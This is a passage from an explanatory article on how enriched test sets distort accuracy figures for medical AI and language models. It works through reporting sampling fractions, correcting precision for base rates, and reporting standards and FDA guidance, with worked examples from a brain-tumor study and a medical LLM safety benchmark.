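The calculation also assumes that the error rates would stay the same in a clinic, which is doubtful, partly because the benchmark's patients are synthetic. The benchmark also draws its benign patients by condition, and the needless escalations cluster in a few conditions. At least 15 of Haiku's 44 came from localized swelling, which makes up only 7% of the benign cases. A clinic that mostly sees colds would probably have fewer needless escalations from either model.

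At a 5% base rate, the table favors a model that misses half of the serious patients over the best one on the leaderboard, and at 1% it favors never escalating anybody. Few doctors would accept either, so the ratio of 7 to 1 is probably wrong as a comparison of harm to individual patients. Cortico calls the ratio provisional and took it from research on triage, where sending about 5% of serious patients too low and 35% of others too high is considered tolerable. Those are percentages of two different groups. In a clinic with 5% serious patients, one percentage point of misses is 0.5 patients per 1,000 and one point of needless escalations is 9.5, so a ratio of 7 to 1 between the percentages means accepting 133 needless escalations to avoid one miss. If misses and needless escalations are weighted 133 to 1 and nothing else is counted, Opus gets 388 penalty points per 1,000 patients and Haiku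 1,158, which restores the published order.

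## Reporting the sampling and the corrected results

On MedSafe-Dx, which of two models ranked higher depended on the share of seriously ill patients and on the penalty for a miss. Readers can check such a result only if the evaluator publishes the numbers behind it. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* found that many studies reported too few figures to fill in the two-by-two table, so the reviewers had to rebuild it from recall, specificity and the numbers of sick and healthy children.

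### A report on the emergency-department software

The simplest order for a report is the order of the work. For the hospital's alert software, it could contain:

1. The source population and dates. These are all 60,000 visits to the emergency department in 2025, of which 600 (1%) involved a time-critical condition.
2. The selection rule. The evaluator defined three strata by final diagnosis and symptoms, drew at random within each, and did not use the software's output.
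3. The sampling fractions, which are 33%, 5% and 2%.
4. The exclusions. The evaluator dropped 10 time-critical visits with missing notes before running the software.
5. The raw counts for each stratum.
6. Recall and specificity with intervals, at a threshold the evaluator fixed before the test.
7. Precision at the hospital's own base rate and at one or two others, with the source of each rate.
8. The assumptions behind each correction.

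The fifth item is the most useful, because a reader can recalculate almost everything else from it. With invented results, it might look like this:

| Stratum | Visits in 2025 | Drawn | Tested | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-critical condition | 600 | 200 | 190 | 171 | 19 |
| Worrying symptom, no time-critical condition | 9,400 | 470 | 470 | 27 | 443 |
| All other visits | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 13 | 987 |

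The next table covers items 6 and 7. Its base rates of 0.5% and 2% stand for the lowest and highest among the other hospitals the developer hopes to supply.

| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 85% to 94% |
| Specificity, patients with a worrying symptom | 94% | 92% to 96% |
| Specificity, all other patients | 99% | 98% to 99% |
| Specificity, weighted to the department | 98.0% | 97.2% to 98.6% |
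| Precision at 0.5% | 18% | 14% to 24% |
| Precision at 1%, this department | 31% | 24% to 39% |
| Precision at 2% | 48% | 39% to 56% |

The table leaves out the precision in the test set, 81% (171 of 211 alerts), which applies only to the mix of cases the evaluator chose.

The report should state each assumption next to the results that depend on it. The weighted specificity assumes random sampling within each stratum. The recall assumes that the ten excluded visits resembled the other 190, so the report should also give the worst-case and best-case recall. All the figures assume that the final diagnoses are correct.

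Estimating precision at the other two base rates requires the stronger assumption that other hospitals differ only in their share of time-critical patients. If a quarter of the remaining patients at the hospital with a 2% base rate had a worrying symptom, compared with 16% here, the false-positive rate there would be about 2.4%, and precision would be 43% instead of 48%. A doctor at that hospital could calculate this from the table of counts, but not from a specificity of 98.0% alone.

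### Correcting a headline

A press release about the same test might claim, "Our AI spots emergencies with 96% accuracy, and four out of five of its alerts are genuine." Both numbers are true of the test set, where the software classified 1,601 of 1,660 visits correctly and 81% of its alerts were right. A hospital manager would still get the wrong idea, because more than two thirds of the alerts in the department itself would be false.

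A correct report would be: "In a test on one hospital's 2025 emergency visits, enriched with time-critical cases, the software flagged 171 of 190 such cases (90%). At that hospital's base rate of 1%, we estimate that about three in ten of its alerts would be correct."

The new version omits accuracy, which is a poor measure for rare conditions. It gives recall as a count, which shows how much evidence there is. It also states the base rate assumed for precision and labels the precision figure an estimate, because nobody has yet measured precision in use. For a manager, the evaluator could add the expected alerts and misses per 1,000 visits.

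### What standards and regulators ask for

Existing standards cover much of the list above, but they tend to omit the sampling fractions. The most relevant is STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests. Its 2015 version calls for a cross-tabulation of test results against reference labels and for confidence intervals. It also requires the "distribution of severity of disease in those with the target condition" and the distribution of alternative diagnoses in everyone else. The EQUATOR Network's *21a. Participants with and without the target condition* explains that these distributions are needed because of the spectrum effect.

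STARD-AI, the version for AI, came out in September 2025 and has 40 items, 14 of them new, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*, one research team's paraphrase of the items applied to its own study, includes a new item on whether the datasets match the distribution of the intended population. An enriched set doesn't, so evaluators should say so and report the sampling fractions, which readers need to correct for the mismatch.

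TRIPOD-LLM is a 2025 reporting guideline for studies of language models. *The performance of large language models in dentomaxillofacial radiology*, a review that adapted its criteria, first checked whether each study clearly described the "source and characteristics of the dataset". A study could meet that criterion by describing its patients well, without reporting that it had sampled, say, a third of the emergencies and 2% of everyone else. Many studies don't meet even that criterion. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies about kidney medicine and found that they often gave incomplete information about their data.

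Reviewers, by contrast, use PROBAST+AI to judge how far they can trust a study of a prediction model. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* describes its 34 questions, 18 of which are about evaluating a model rather than developing it. The first group covers where the data came from, how researchers collected them and whether they are representative, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*. A reviewer could reasonably mark an enriched set down on these questions even if the evaluator had corrected for the enrichment, so it helps to describe the weighting in the same paragraph as the sampling.

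The FDA addresses enrichment more directly in its 2022 guidance on computer-assisted detection, which it still listed as final in July 2026. The agency warns that extra diseased cases bias precision and negative predictive value, and that any corrected figure must rely on "an estimate of prevalence external to the study". It also warns that a stress test can exaggerate the benefit of software that helps doctors most with difficult cases. Manufacturers should report the numbers of diseased and normal cases, broken down by features such as lesion size and disease stage. If they reuse test cases, they should report results separately for reused and new cases.

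The same guidance does not call for sampling fractions or weights, and it gives no advice on choosing the outside prevalence. Two manufacturers could follow it and still calculate precision at prevalences that differ tenfold. It is also nonbinding, like all FDA guidance.

In its newer draft on AI in medical devices generally, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they chose any operating point and how their data represent the intended patients, including disease severity and the "distribution of the disease spectrum". Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The draft's list of characteristics for showing that data are representative does not include the rate at which a manufacturer sampled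 each group.

### Brain tumors at six base rates

Doctors often inject a contrast agent containing gadolinium before a brain scan because some tumors take it up and appear brighter, which radiologists call enhancement. Some patients can't have the injection, and doctors would like to use it less in children and people who need frequent scans. In *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict from scans without contrast whether a tumor would enhance. They tested it on 1,109 scans, 992 (89.4%) of which showed an enhancing tumor. The model's recall was 91.5% and its specificity was 74.4%.

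At that base rate the model looks excellent at finding enhancement and nearly useless at ruling it out. The proposed use is closer to the opposite, since a doctor would want to skip the injection for patients the model clears. Ruffle and colleagues therefore published the predictive values at other base rates as well:

| Base rate | Precision | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 89.4% (test set) | 0.968 | 0.510 |
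| 80% | 0.935 | 0.687 |
| 50% | 0.781 | 0.898 |
| 30% | 0.605 | 0.953 |
| 20% | 0.472 | 0.972 |
| 10% | 0.284 | 0.988 |

They also consider a rate of about 30% realistic for follow-up scans. At that rate, they estimate that using the model would avoid 546 injections and miss 25 enhancing tumors per 1,000 scans. This is good practice because readers can find the row closest to their own clinic's rate, and because they warn readers in the discussion of the results not to rely on the test set's prevalence.

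The table would be better with intervals. The study estimated specificity from 117 scans without enhancement, 30 of which the model wrongly flagged, and its interval is 66.7% to 82.5%. At a 10% base rate, that range alone allows a precision from about 23% to 37%.

Ruffle and colleagues treat recall and specificity as "properties of the model and therefore constant across prevalences", which is doubtful for follow-up scans. In their results, the model finds only about half of the tiniest lesions, compared with more than 90% of those of at least 2 cubic centimeters, and a tumor that has just started to grow back will probably be small. If recall on follow-up scans were 70%, the negative predictive value at a 30% base rate would be 85% instead of 95%, and the model would miss 90 enhancing tumors per 1,000 scans instead of 25.

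Sampling weights can't replace this assumption. The study's high base rate comes from pooling ten existing collections of brain-tumor scans, and Ruffle and colleagues did not compile how many scans the providers of the public collections had screened. Without those counts, nobody can calculate how many screened scans each test scan represents, so the base-rate formula is the only correction available.

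One comparison in the appendix also mixes two base rates. It compares the model's precision of 0.968 with 0.680 for eleven radiologists on the same task, but each radiologist read 50 scans with enhancement and 50 without. At that 50% base rate, the model's precision is 0.781, so its lead is 10 points, not 29. Balanced accuracy is a fairer comparison, and the model still leads, by 0.830 to 0.698.

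### Separate scores for each level of risk

A table of base rates shows the mix of positives and negatives. Many tests of language models instead mix questions of very different seriousness, with no division into positives and negatives. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of these, the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark. Specialist physicians developed and reviewed 2,069 written clinical questions covering 26 hospital departments. Each question tests one of 30 criteria, such as recognizing a critical illness or following a guideline, and each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5 for clinical risk.

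The six models tested in mid-2025 averaged 57.2% overall, and their scores were 13.3% lower on high-risk questions (levels 4 and 5) than on the rest. Someone who saw only the overall average would miss this difference. The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices notes more generally that "acceptable performance in certain subgroups may mask lower performance in other subgroups".

Even the 13.3% needs the two scores beside it, because it could mean a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. If the models averaged 60% on ordinary questions, a relative fall would put them at 52% on high-risk ones, and a fall in percentage points would put them at about 47%.

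The overall score is also hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues multiply each question's score by its risk weight. The calculation resembles the reweighting of an enriched sample, but it uses weights for harm instead of sampling weights, which measure how common a case is. Comparing two invented models on a test with equal numbers of level 1 and level 5 questions illustrates the difference.

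| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 questions | 80% | 30% |
| Level 5 questions | 50% | 60% |
| Total with risk weights of 1 and 5 | 55% | 55% |
| Average if 95% of real questions are level 1 | 78.5% | 31.5% |

A and B have the same total, although A is much better in ordinary use and B is safer in an emergency. An evaluator should first publish the score and number of questions for each level, then any combined score with its weights and the reason for them.

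Averaging over models also hides differences. On fatal drug interactions, the six models averaged about 47%, but individual scores ranged from 1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 99% for MedGPT, a medical model from the Chinese company Medlinker. Wang and colleagues disclose that Medlinker employs several members of the research team and that DeepSeek-R1, another of the six, graded all the answers, including its own. All six models are now well out of date, so the benchmark's design is more useful than its ranking.

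### Questions for readers

A reader of a report on an enriched test can find most problems with a few questions:

- What larger group did the cases come from, and what share of each kind did the evaluator draw?
- Did anyone choose cases by looking at the answers of this system or a competing one?
- How many positive cases, and how many false alarms, do the main figures depend on?
- Who decided the right answers, and could they see the system's answers first?
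- What base rate does the precision assume, and does it match the place where I would use the system?
- How did the system score on the most dangerous cases alone?
- If the report compares two systems, or a system with doctors, did both face the same mix of cases?
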